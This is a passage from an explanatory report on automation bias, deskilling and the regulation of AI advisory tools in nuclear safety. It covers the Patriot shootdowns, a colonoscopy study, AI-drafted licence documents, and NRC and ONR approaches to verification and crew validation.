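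However, the simulator experiment may have missed a real effect. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They objected to the kind of automation the experiment used and to how it measured operators' understanding of the situation. They also pointed out that it did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure. In their view, the operators' own ratings gave some support to the effect.

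They also questioned whether the experiment was large enough, a common problem because professional crews are scarce and expensive. If each crew works with only one degree of automation, an experiment with 10 crews per group has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would require about 64 crews per group. Testing the same crews under several conditions reduces the number needed, but crews may then learn from one run to the next.

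The simulator study is good evidence that the trade-off isn't automatic, but only weak evidence that trained crews are immune to it. The laboratory studies are good evidence that the effect exists, though we can infer little from them about its size in a particular control room. An experiment to settle the question would need professional crews, a measure of routine performance, and an automated adviser that works well for a long time before it gives a wrong recommendation.

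### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them, and fires missiles with or without an operator's approval, depending on its mode. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a unit near the Kuwaiti border hit a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew members. On 2 April, another unit hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In both cases, the system had classified the aircraft as a missile.

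According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so the crew believed they were the target. They sent an electronic identification request and got no reply. Some of the unit's communications equipment had not arrived from the United States, so they had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. Their training had focused on recognising general types of threat, not on identifying false alarms. The inquiry thought that if they had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

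Stein draws on a 2017 analysis in which John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist, blamed unwarranted trust in the system's classifications. Hawley attributed this trust more to how the Army had developed the system, trained its operators and shaped their attitudes than to individual mistakes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) also uses Army and Navy air-defence incidents as one of its three case studies of the problem.

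The Tornado case doesn't perfectly fit the definition of an error of commission, because the definition requires contrary evidence to be available and the crew had very little. The missing reply to their identification request seemed to confirm the computer's answer, although a friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder would also have been silent. Following the system may have been reasonable given what the crew could see, and the organisation had left them little alternative.

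The second case also went beyond advice. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) reports that nobody gave an order to fire at the F/A-18. A commander ordered the launchers made ready, and Patriot then launched by itself because it was in automatic mode. The operators had a role in setting up the launch, but Patriot controlled the last step.

False alarms were also likely to be common compared with real threats, because coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of missions while Iraq fired only a small number of ballistic missiles. As with the equipment alarms above, even a low rate of misclassification could produce many false alarms for each real missile. This was a reason to doubt the screen, but an operator trained mainly to react quickly to missiles would probably not think of it.

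A reactor crew usually has more time than the Patriot operators had, along with independent gauges and a separate protection system. Its situation would be closer to theirs if an AI diagnosis were the only readable summary of hundreds of alarms and the crew had a minute to act on it.

### From laboratory subjects to trained crews

Laboratory experiments may exaggerate over-reliance in some ways, because many participants are students who know little about the task and lose nothing if a simulated aircraft crashes. Stein notes that experts are generally less vulnerable than novices, although reviews still find that experts make errors of omission and commission. Even studies in industrial control-room simulators often use people in training. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested 92 people on a simulated formaldehyde plant. Most were master's students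 in chemical engineering, and the average age was 25. One of the four groups had AI support, but it also had better alarms and on-screen procedures, so the effect of the AI could be isolated only by comparing that group with the one that had the same improvements without AI.

In other ways, experiments may understate over-reliance. Skitka's students encountered a faulty announcement or instruction every five or six minutes on average, which should have kept them alert. A good industrial tool might run for weeks without an obvious mistake, long enough for its users to lose the habit of checking. Participants also know somebody is watching them, and an hour-long session can't show what happens over a year.

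Professionals also follow wrong automated advice. Pilots followed false alerts in simulators, and Swedish doctors left 40 percent of the software's false diagnoses uncorrected in normal practice. The students in Skitka's study followed 65 percent of wrong instructions, but that figure is not an estimate for a reactor crew. A crew's rate could be far lower with clear gauges and plenty of time, or higher when many alarms sound at once.

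There is even less evidence about slow work, such as reviewing a safety analysis or a maintenance plan. Reviewers have time to check the AI's work and must record their reasons, and several people may look at the same document. Stein warns that each may assume someone else has checked the AI's work. AI is not yet widely used in nuclear regulatory review, so his warning is based mainly on evidence from aviation, medicine and air defence.

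## Loss of skill and measures against over-reliance

Most experiments on reliance last an hour or two, but a plant may use the same AI adviser for ten years. In that time people get used to it, do less of the work themselves and settle into habits about who checks what.

### How reliance changes over months and years

A more accurate AI adviser gives its users less practice at catching errors. Suppose a reviewer reads 20 AI findings a week. If 2 percent are wrong, she sees an error about every two and a half weeks. With a newer model that is wrong 0.2 percent of the time, she sees one about twice a year. Stein expects reviewers in that position to become habituated and take the lack of an AI warning as evidence that nothing is wrong. A test of how well they check in the tool's first month may therefore be a poor predictor of how well they check two years later.

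Skills also fade without use. An engineer who reads summaries instead of full safety analyses may eventually be unable to tell a bad summary from a good one. The plant would still produce as many reviews as before, so nobody would notice the loss until the AI failed.

Adding more reviewers helps less than it should if they rely on each other. Suppose (these figures are invented) that each of three reviewers catches 60 percent of errors and works independently:

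share of errors that all three miss = 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 6 percent

If three reviewers each assume that the others have checked, and so each catch only 20 percent of errors, about 51 percent of errors get past all three, compared with 40 percent for a single careful reviewer.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best field evidence on loss of skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors performed without this software after they had become used to it.

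Four Polish centres installed the software in late 2021 for a trial in which they used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations from roughly three months before and three months after installation, excluding each centre's first 100 examinations with the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Examinations | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
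|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4 percent |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4 percent |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3 percent |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The last row is puzzling because the doctors found no more adenomas with the AI than they had found unaided a few months earlier, whereas this kind of AI raised detection by about 8 points across 20 randomised trials. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit because doctors in the comparison group had already grown dependent on the AI. But the same numbers would appear if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

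That is a real possibility, because the caseload changed halfway through. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers could adjust only for differences they had on record, and they didn't know why more than a third of the patients were examined. They also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so they couldn't tell whether busier doctors had hurried.

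About two-thirds of the overall fall in detection rate came from the five women among the doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The rate for the 14 men went from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a difference that could be chance. Doctors with unusually high rates in one period tend to have rates closer to average in the next, with or without AI, and the researchers acknowledge this problem for the centres that started highest.

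A comparison with centres that didn't install AI during the same months would have helped to separate these explanations. The study gives hospitals a good reason to monitor their doctors' unaided performance, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the decline.

Even if AI caused the decline, "loss of skill" may be the wrong name for it. The doctors had 28 years of experience on average and are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors had become less motivated and focused. If so, their attention might return quickly once the AI is gone, without the retraining that lost knowledge would require.

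Pilots have worked with ordinary automation for much longer. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with mental work that the automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. If AI advisers have the same effect, operators would have more trouble working out which pump to start than remembering how to start it.

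### Remedies with experiments behind them

Having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's prevents the AI from narrowing their search for alternatives. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose ingredient swaps that would cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Taken together, these designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than a design that immediately showed the suggestion with an explanation. They didn't eliminate over-reliance, and people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

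The main drawback of requiring an independent judgement is the time it takes, since the person has to do the whole job unaided. If each judgement takes two hours, covering 200 findings takes 400 hours, while covering only the 20 that matter most to safety takes 40.

**Showing uncertainty.** A confidence display helps people decide which outputs to check. In an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), 30 pilots flew a simulator with an aid that diagnosed ice on the wings or tail. Those who could see how the aid's confidence was changing stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a wrong response. Wording can have a similar effect. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave people a language model's answers to medical questions. When the answers included first-person expressions of doubt, people agreed with them less and were more accurate.

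Displaying a model's confidence is easy, but the confidence has to be accurate. If a model reports 95 percent confidence in answers that are right only 70 percent of the time, the display discourages people from looking for the errors.

Linking a claim to its source makes it quicker to check, so a busy person is more likely to check it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how explanations and sources affected 308 people's reliance on a model's answers. Explanations made people rely more on the answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when sources were included.

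Someone still has to open the links, and they only help with checking what the AI wrote. If the AI left out a hazard, there is no sentence about it to link to a source.

Letting people experience an aid's failures is more effective than telling them it can fail. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had deliberately been shown the aid failing during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not thoroughly enough. Stein reports that aviation training also reduces the bias without removing it.

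Trainers need simulator time and believable failures. If they overdo the failures, staff may start to reject good advice. The effect of the training may also wear off after months without an error, so a plant would probably have to repeat it.

**Personal accountability.** Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, told some students that they would have to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer automation-bias errors. But the same approach made no significant difference to the professional pilots described earlier, so asking people to sign a form probably does little by itself.

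Over-reliance also depends on what people are held accountable for. An engineer who must explain every late report has a reason to check AI outputs less. If a plant punishes honest mistakes, its staff may stop recording their doubts.

### Remedies that are still mostly proposals

A plant could add known errors to the AI's output and count how many its staff catch. Airport security has long used a version of this, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. People miss such items in large part because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* that volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did.

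It is less clear that planted errors would keep an engineer alert through a 200-page document, but they would at least show whether she is. Suppose reviewers change 12 percent of an AI's findings in the first few months and 3 percent a year later. Either the AI has improved or the reviewers are checking less carefully. If they caught nine of ten planted errors at the start and catch five of ten now, less careful checking becomes a more likely explanation. With only ten errors in each test, though, a drop this large would occur by chance about 1 time in 14 even if the reviewers were as careful as before. A planted error could be left in the real document, so somebody has to keep a list and remove every one, or run the test on a copy.

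Surprisingly little evidence supports regular work without AI, the obvious remedy for loss of skill. The doctors in the Polish study did almost half of their later examinations with the AI switched off. If their decline was real, this unaided practice didn't prevent it. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

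Practising without AI can also reduce safety, because if the AI helps, patients examined on days without it get worse care. Industrial staff can avoid this by practising on old cases whose answers the trainers know. Such exercises may not preserve every skill, but managers would at least see which ones are fading. Staff can only practise this way if the old data, analysis tools and procedures are kept in working order.

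### Stein's case about slow review

In a nuclear safety review, specialists read an analysis of what could go wrong at a plant and why its safeguards are good enough. A technical review can take months, and a licensing decision can take years. An AI adviser might summarise the analysis, check it against the rules or flag unusual claims.

Stein accepts that this setting removes some of the pressure that makes people follow bad advice, but he doesn't think time alone protects reviewers. A written justification helps because it makes the reviewer work through the evidence, but not if she pastes in the AI's reasoning.

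Slow review also leads to habituation, fading skills and diluted responsibility over the long term. The documents are too long for anyone to absorb easily in full, so reviewers are tempted to let the AI read them instead. Stein proposes five controls.

| Control | What it means in a safety review |
|---|---|
| Independent verification | For the findings that matter most to safety, a qualified reviewer makes an initial assessment before seeing the AI's. |
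| Uncertainty and limits | Each finding comes with its assumptions, the AI's known weaknesses and how close the case is to a threshold. |
| Traceability | Each finding links to the rule, source document and factual claims behind it. |
| Manual review exercises | Staff do selected reviews without AI on a fixed schedule. |
| Accountability and monitoring | A named person answers for each judgement, and managers track how often reviewers accept, change or dispute the AI's findings and how many planted errors they catch. |

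Stein's five controls are sensible, and most resemble something that has worked in an experiment. But those experiments mostly involved short tasks, and Stein reports no test of the controls in a real review office. Independent verification looks the most valuable because it can also catch omissions. A reviewer who has listed the hazards herself can notice that the AI's list is missing one, which traceability can't show her.

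Managers could also undermine all five without meaning to. A reviewer who gets a reputation for holding up licences by disputing the AI's findings will learn to dispute fewer of them. Stein therefore wants reviewers to record their doubts and the alternatives they considered, so that disagreement becomes a normal part of the work.

### A 208-page licence document in a day

AI can also write the documents that reviewers read. Gordian, a tool made by the start-up Everstar, produced the 208-page document mentioned earlier, which the Department of Energy (2026) announced in March. The department said that the tool took one day and that a team would typically need four to six weeks.

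According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the document was one chapter of an application to the NRC for a generic high-temperature gas reactor, a design that Idaho National Laboratory uses for studies like this. Gordian worked from safety analyses that experts had written for the site, the reactor and a test facility. Experts had also written instructions specifying what each section must contain and restricting the AI to claims it could cite. The AI's job was therefore mainly to convert existing analysis into the form the NRC expects.

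The expert who reviewed the chapter compared it to a "Revision 0 document", or first version. The department praised its quality and depth, and said Gordian had identified information missing from the sources. This is useful because people can miss the same gap several times. But Gordian also had trouble distinguishing a safety limit from a normal operating range. Suppose operators normally keep the coolant between 740 and 760 degrees Celsius, and the safety limit is 850 (invented figures). A document that gives 850 as the top of the normal range would let operators run the reactor up to the point where damage becomes a concern.

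The department says Gordian's design ensures that its output is "computed and verified, not inferred", which is hard to reconcile with that mistake. The comparison of one day with four to six weeks is also incomplete, because neither the department nor Nuclear News reports how long the experts spent writing the instructions and checking the result. If each page contains ten claims and each takes three minutes to check, then

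checking time = 208 × 10 × 3 minutes = 104 hours

or about two and a half weeks for one person. That would still be a large saving compared with a team working for a month.

A month earlier, Idaho National Laboratory had published a more detailed trial of a different tool. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to draft a chapter about a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor in a test facility, and nuclear safety analysts then read the draft.

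The draft included systems that belong to other kinds of reactor, such as boric acid control and emergency core cooling. It gave the reactor a power of 600 megawatts, although the facility can host at most 20. It also contained leftover instructions and bits of conversation between the AI agents that had written it. A specialist would catch most of these errors but might miss a slightly wrong pressure limit.

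The analysts still estimated that starting from this draft would halve the work, but nobody timed it, and there was no human-written chapter in the same format to compare the draft with. GPT-4o was also an old model by then, and newer models did better in the team's comparison.

The trial showed a trade-off in linking a draft to its sources. The software passes document excerpts to the model only if they match the topic closely enough. When Sinha Roy and colleagues set a low threshold for this match, the draft included many plausible features that are common in nuclear plants but that the source documents didn't clearly support. At the strictest setting, the draft stayed close to the sources but left out details such as the wind and snow loads.

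### Whether writing a safety case is safety work

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a plant is safe enough to operate. Guerra and Khlaaf, two safety specialists writing for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, object to using AI to generate safety cases at all. They argue that the people responsible for a plant write licensing documents in order to understand its risks, compare designs and work out how to control the hazards, and that the documents themselves are not the purpose of licensing. A company that gets its safety case from an AI may have a good document without having learned what it needs to know.

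In their view, expert review doesn't solve the problem. A fluent draft can contain subtle errors and omissions that automation bias makes hard for even specialists to spot. Checking a draft carefully enough could take longer than writing it. They cite a 2025 trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19 percent slower, and a NASA report from the same year that found no studies of how automating safety arguments affects the people who supervise the work, or of how its cost compares with that of other methods.

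Guerra and Khlaaf both support nuclear energy, according to the AI Now Institute, and Guerra says it is safe partly because people spend so much time on licensing. The institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls for keeping AI out of that work altogether.

The people who use these tools reply that experts remain in charge. The Department of Energy describes its approach as "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate", and a spokesperson told Nuclear News that the aim is to move experts from drafting to refining and reviewing. They can also point out that the Gordian trial started from analyses that people had already done. Copying a description of the cooling system into another format probably teaches an engineer little.

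That reply is fairly convincing for reformatting but much weaker for original analysis. Engineers who work out for themselves how a pump could fail may discover that the design needs changing, and they lose that chance if they start by correcting an AI's list. Reformatting and analysis are also harder to separate than they look, since the confusion between limits and operating ranges arose during a reformatting task. Sinha Roy and colleagues count it as an advantage that the Idaho draft came from a team without nuclear safety specialists, but this is close to what Guerra and Khlaaf fear.

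The evidence on speed doesn't settle the dispute, because the programmers used tools from early 2025 on a different kind of task and the 50 percent saving at Idaho is an estimate. Researchers could run a fairer test by giving one team of engineers an AI draft with planted errors and having another team write the same chapter themselves. They could compare the hours spent and the errors left at the end. A month later, they could ask both teams to explain, without looking at the document, why a particular limit has the value it does. If the team with the AI draft did as well on all three measures, the objection would be much weaker.

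Until someone runs such a test, companies could use AI to convert and format finished analyses, and have engineers do the hazard analysis before they see any draft. The engineer who signs the chapter should also be able to defend it without the AI's help.

### Regulators that use AI themselves

The NRC is also adopting AI for its own work. Its chief data officer, Basia Sall, told FedScoop (2026) that the agency was taking a "metered" approach because going too fast could set it back. It introduced its first internal AI tool, SimplifAI, in 2025. For 2026, it planned to try out AI agents and extend AI to licensing, inspections and acceptance reviews, which determine whether an application is complete enough to examine. NRC plans also mention curated data sets for staff and the public. The NRC lists reviewing licence renewals and requests to raise a reactor's power among the AI uses under way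 or in development. Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Atomic Canyon have agreed to work on automating parts of licence application reviews.

Stein points out that the NRC's guidance on people and automation covers the plants it regulates, so the agency's own reviewers need equivalent rules. An AI that helps decide whether an application is complete has a particularly large influence, because reviewers may not check for items it has marked as present.

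The danger grows if applicants and regulators use the same AI model. Suppose a model tends to overlook flooding from a burst pipe inside a building. It leaves that hazard out of the application, and the regulator's copy doesn't detect the omission. This would be a common-cause failure, even though the two organisations are independent. Using a different model would help somewhat, though models trained on the same public documents may overlook the same hazards. A human reviewer who lists the hazards before reading either AI's output is a better safeguard, provided she has practised enough to keep the skill.

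## How regulators verify an advisory system

A regulator reviewing an AI advisory system has to check the model, its individual outputs and the people who use them. A diagnosis tool that is right in 99 of 100 tests can still make a plant less safe if the crew follows it when it is wrong. Regulators check the model and its outputs mostly through verification, which compares them with stated requirements. They check the people through validation, which tests whether the tool and its users can do the job together in realistic conditions.

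### Checking the model

Between September 2025 and March 2026, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) ran a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and companies work out how to justify a new technology before anyone deploys it. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes one case, a tool that inspects X-ray images of welds. One model sorts the images into clear and defective, and another decides which defects need action. A radiographer reviews every image with an actionable defect, but only a sample of the cleared ones.

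The tool's developers have to show with 95 percent confidence that it finds 90 percent of actionable defects. Any such figure depends on the data used, and manufacturers make few bad welds, so developers may need artificial defects or images from other kinds of work. In this case they trained and tested the models only on images with defects, so they can't tell from their tests how often the tool would flag a sound weld. ONR wants companies to decide, when they write the requirements, how to balance false alarms, which waste time, against missed defects, which can cause leaks.

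Re-examining a few cleared images is a weak check for missed defects. Suppose the tool clears 10,000 images and 5 of them show defects it missed. If the radiographer looks again at a random 5 percent,

chance of finding at least one missed defect = 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23 percent

so the sample will usually look perfect.

The required accuracy depends on what else protects people. Another sandbox tool watches video of falling drops of radioactive sludge, estimates how runny the sludge is, and advises staff how full to fill a storage container. Its preliminary target is to judge two of every three drops correctly. That would be far too low for inspecting welds, but here qualified staff make the final decision.

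Test data also have to be independent of the training data. Developers normally set some data aside and check that the model's errors are about as small on those data as on the training data. But the two sets can be related by accident. If the training set includes one X-ray of a weld and the test set includes another of the same weld from a different angle, the model may recognise the weld instead of the defect. Developers should therefore keep all images of one weld in the same set, and preferably test on welds from a different factory.

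A test result applies only to the use that the developers tested. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission give the example of a camera system that detects fires in an ordinary building. If a plant reused it in a room with safety equipment, the lighting and machinery might look nothing like the training images. ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) advises companies that make such a change to assume the old training data are no longer adequate, and to analyse the hazards of each new use.

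A model can also become less accurate without changing. In data drift, the inputs no longer resemble the training data, for example because a new X-ray scanner produces brighter images. In model drift, the correct answer for the same input changes. For example, a vibration level that indicated a worn bearing in an old pump may be normal in its replacement. A plant can detect drift by regularly comparing the tool's answers with inspections or repairs that show what was wrong.

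ONR doesn't expect a complete retest every time a plant changes the tool or anything that feeds it data. The plant should first assess whether the change affects the inputs, data quality, the model's behaviour or any safety function that relies on it. This is harder if the plant rents a language model over the internet, because the supplier may replace the model without warning and make the old test results irrelevant. The contract should fix the version and require notice of changes. Suppliers may be reluctant to share evidence they regard as their intellectual property, but the plant remains legally accountable.

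After a change, staff can run the old tests again and look for cases that the previous version got right and the new one gets wrong. They should also keep some test cases secret, because developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes the same tests will eventually fit it to those tests.

### How many tests a low error rate needs

If a tool is wrong in a share *p* of cases, it has a chance of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of passing *n* independent tests without an error. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough tests to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

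(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

| Error rate to rule out | Tests needed with no errors | Tests needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

The first row matches the target for the weld tool. Its developers could meet that target by testing the tool on 29 defective welds, if it found every one. An adviser for severe accidents might have to meet the target in the last row, but commercial nuclear power has had only a handful of severe accidents in about 70 years.

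Simulators can produce 30,000 accidents, but the formula assumes that the cases are independent and representative of real ones. If a simulator miscalculates how a melted core behaves, a model trained and tested on it will learn the mistake and still pass every test. A second simulator from a different team would reveal some of these errors. Testers also have to count accidents rather than readings, because a simulated accident recorded every second for an hour produces 3,600 sets of readings but is only one case.

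The three regulators conclude that testing alone can't give significant assurance that most AI systems are safe, because the systems are too complex. One alternative is to assume that the AI will be wrong. According to the trade magazine Operations Engineer, advice from the UK's 2023 sandbox pilot was to set the AI's probability of failure to 1 wherever a failure could have significant consequences, until better techniques exist. In

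chance of harm = chance the AI is wrong × chance that nothing else catches the error

the second term then has to meet the whole safety target by itself. If an independent protection system already meets that target, nobody needs 30,000 tests of the AI.

The approach is harder to apply to an advisory system, because the crew often has to catch the error. The second term has to be measured in crews that receive wrong advice. The crew's record without AI is not a substitute, because bad advice can mislead people who would have managed well alone.

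### Checking each output

Output checks run while the tool is in use, so they can catch errors in situations that nobody tested. The most dependable ones use physics or fixed rules. In a steam generator, for instance, water that flows in must leave as steam or raise the level. If an AI tool reports a leak of 20 kilograms per second while inflow, outflow and level balance to within 2 kilograms per second, conventional software can mark the diagnosis as inconsistent.

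This check rules out only impossible diagnoses. A sticking valve and a slowing pump may reduce the flow by the same amount, so the check would not catch a diagnosis that named the wrong one. The check also fails if it shares a fault with the AI, such as a broken flow meter that supplies data to both.

A check can also miss errors if it covers only some of the cases. One of the sandbox tools uses a camera to pick out certain items of nuclear waste, and a separate gamma detector then verifies how radioactive those items are. The model currently finds about 80 percent of the items. The existing manual process also uses gamma checks, and it puts no waste in the wrong category. If the detector measures only the items the AI has picked out, it can't find the roughly 20 percent that the AI misses.

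Software can confirm that a document cited by a language model exists and that a number appears in it, but a person usually has to read the passage to tell whether it supports the claim. The number can still match when a draft confuses a safety limit with a normal operating range, as Gordian's did. The plant should also store the inputs, the model version and the output so that an investigator can reconstruct the advice.

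A tool should refuse to answer when its inputs are too different from its training data. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the Southwest Research Institute, in work for the NRC, recommended that AI systems actively detect such inputs. Software can do this by measuring how far a combination of readings is from the nearest training cases. Checking each reading separately can miss the problem. Suppose the training data include coolant temperatures from 20 to 320 degrees Celsius and pressures from 1 to 160 bar. A reading of 300 degrees at 20 bar is within both ranges, but water at that pressure boils at about 212 degrees, so the coolant has turned to steam. If the training data contain no such accident, the tool has no basis for advice.

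The tool will then give no answer mostly in unusual accidents, when the crew would most like help. A supplier should therefore report how often this happens in accident scenarios, and the crew has to practise working without the tool.

### Testing crews with wrong advice

The NRC's main guide for reviewing how people and control rooms work together is *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* by O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2012), known as NUREG-0711. One of its last steps is integrated system validation, which in outline works like this:

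1. The designers choose a range of scenarios, including normal operation, accidents, and failures of instruments and displays.
2. Crews who resemble the plant's operators, and who had no part in the design, run the scenarios in a full simulator of the control room and plant.
3. Evaluators record how the plant behaves, whether the crew completes its tasks, how well the crew understands the situation and how heavy the workload is.
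4. The evaluators compare the results with criteria that they set beforehand. The designers correct what went wrong and test the corrections.

The guide is older than today's AI advisers. If a plant followed it to evaluate an AI tool that gave good advice throughout, the results would show only how well the crew works with good advice. To learn how the crew handles wrong advice, the evaluators have to make the tool give some and miss some faults.

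In such a trial, each crew would face comparable faults with no advice, right advice and wrong advice. The runs without advice are essential because crews make some mistakes anyway, and the evaluators would otherwise blame these on the tool. Here are invented results for 24 runs of each kind:

| | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the crew chose the wrong response | 3 | 1 | 9 |
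| Runs in which the crew checked an independent reading before acting | 24 | 15 | 14 |
| Typical time to the correct response | 6 minutes | 4 minutes | 11 minutes |

The tool saves two minutes when it is right and adds five when it is wrong. Part of the reason is in the middle row, which shows that crews acted on wrong advice without an independent check in 10 of 24 runs. Having them write down their own diagnosis first might fix this. If they had checked the gauges every time and still followed the tool, the plant would need clearer gauges or better training in reading them. Crews followed or were misled by wrong advice in 9 of 24 runs, but the true share could be anywhere from about 19 to 59 percent.

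A good result with crews would reduce the number of tests the model needs. Suppose the model and crew together should be wrong less than once in 10,000 cases. If crews miss 1 in 20 of the model's errors, the model's own error rate has to be below 1 in 500, which takes about 1,500 tests. If they miss half, it has to be below 1 in 5,000, which takes about 15,000. But by the formula above, showing that crews miss fewer than 1 in 20 takes 59 runs with wrong advice in which they miss nothing. (The combined result also carries only about 90 percent confidence, because either estimate could be wrong.)

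A realistic test needs many runs because wrong advice must be rare. Crews who see it in every third run will soon distrust the tool. If only one recommendation in 20 is wrong, presenting 59 wrong ones takes 1,180 runs. A plant could spread these over the simulator training its crews already do, inserting wrong advice without warning and explaining it afterwards.

### The NRC's gap analysis and its next strategy

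In June 2023 the NRC began to assess whether its existing rules could accommodate AI. The study, published in October 2024, covered the agency's regulations and more than 500 Regulatory Guides, which describe methods that NRC staff accept for meeting the regulations. For each guide, the Southwest Research Institute asked whether a plant could use AI for the work the guide covers, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow it, and whether the guide would help anyone evaluate the AI.

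According to Nuclear Engineering International, 71 guides had potential gaps in eight categories. The largest category was periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, where guides assume that a person does the work. Others include radiation safety, where some tasks require a certified professional, and initial test programmes, which might need extra tests for AI. Another covers clean air and low radiation in the control room, which would matter less if nobody worked there.

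A few regulations could block AI outright. The rules for modelling emergency core cooling and for calculating how well steel resists cracking require physics-based models with particular features, so a company can't simply replace those models with a neural network.

The NRC found its framework generally sufficient, mostly in the sense that the rules leave room for AI. They usually require an action without specifying who or what performs it. But the institute generally found the guidance insufficient for reviewers to evaluate calculations made with AI. It suggested writing new guides on issues that affect many areas instead of amending dozens of old ones. *Artificial Intelligence Preparedness*, a presentation by an NRC data scientist (Dennis, 2025), adds that existing AI standards from professional societies don't readily fill the gaps.

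The NRC's current AI strategy doesn't fill them either. Flanders's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* concentrates on the data, technology and staff the agency needs for its own use of AI. At a public workshop in September 2026, officials said a rewritten strategy for 2027 and beyond would appear within months. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* quotes the agency's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, who wants to measure success by results such as inspectors spending less time on administrative work. She said that for AI at the plants it regulates, the NRC needs to understand what a system does, what evidence there is and how it could fail. These are the right questions, but a plant can't tell from them how much evidence is enough.

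In early November, NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) still listed the plan from September 2025. The agency switched to the term "super intelligence" after an executive order of 29 September 2026. The page explains that the new term refers to the same systems, so a document-search tool doesn't need different evidence because of the change.

### ONR's present position

UK nuclear law mostly sets goals. A company must show that it has reduced risks as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be far out of proportion to the risk it would remove. The company can use AI if its safety case shows that the whole arrangement, including the AI, meets this test. It must compare the AI with the alternatives over the life of the plant, often with little operating experience to draw on.

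ONR found no fundamental incompatibility between the sandbox tools and the existing framework, and it considers goal-setting regulation better suited to AI than detailed rules. But ONR was assessing its own framework, and it based this favourable view on a few tools of the most manageable kind, each of which performs a single task and stops learning before it enters service. The findings are not a formal regulatory position, and ONR (2026) stressed that an independent team will judge any real application.

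ONR is more cautious about serious hazards. Research it commissioned, published in April 2026, found no suitable way yet to assure the safety and security of AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but concluded that plants could still use AI in many applications if they combined it with other technology. A company would start with strict controls and could relax some as it gained experience. It should decide beforehand what experience would justify that, because a first year without incidents may mean only that no difficult situations arose.

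The sandbox discussions also covered loss of skill. Regulators and companies agreed that a safety case has to consider how reliance on AI will affect staff over the long term, especially if people make the final decision or have to step in when the AI is unavailable.

### The IAEA report and the RegLab exercise

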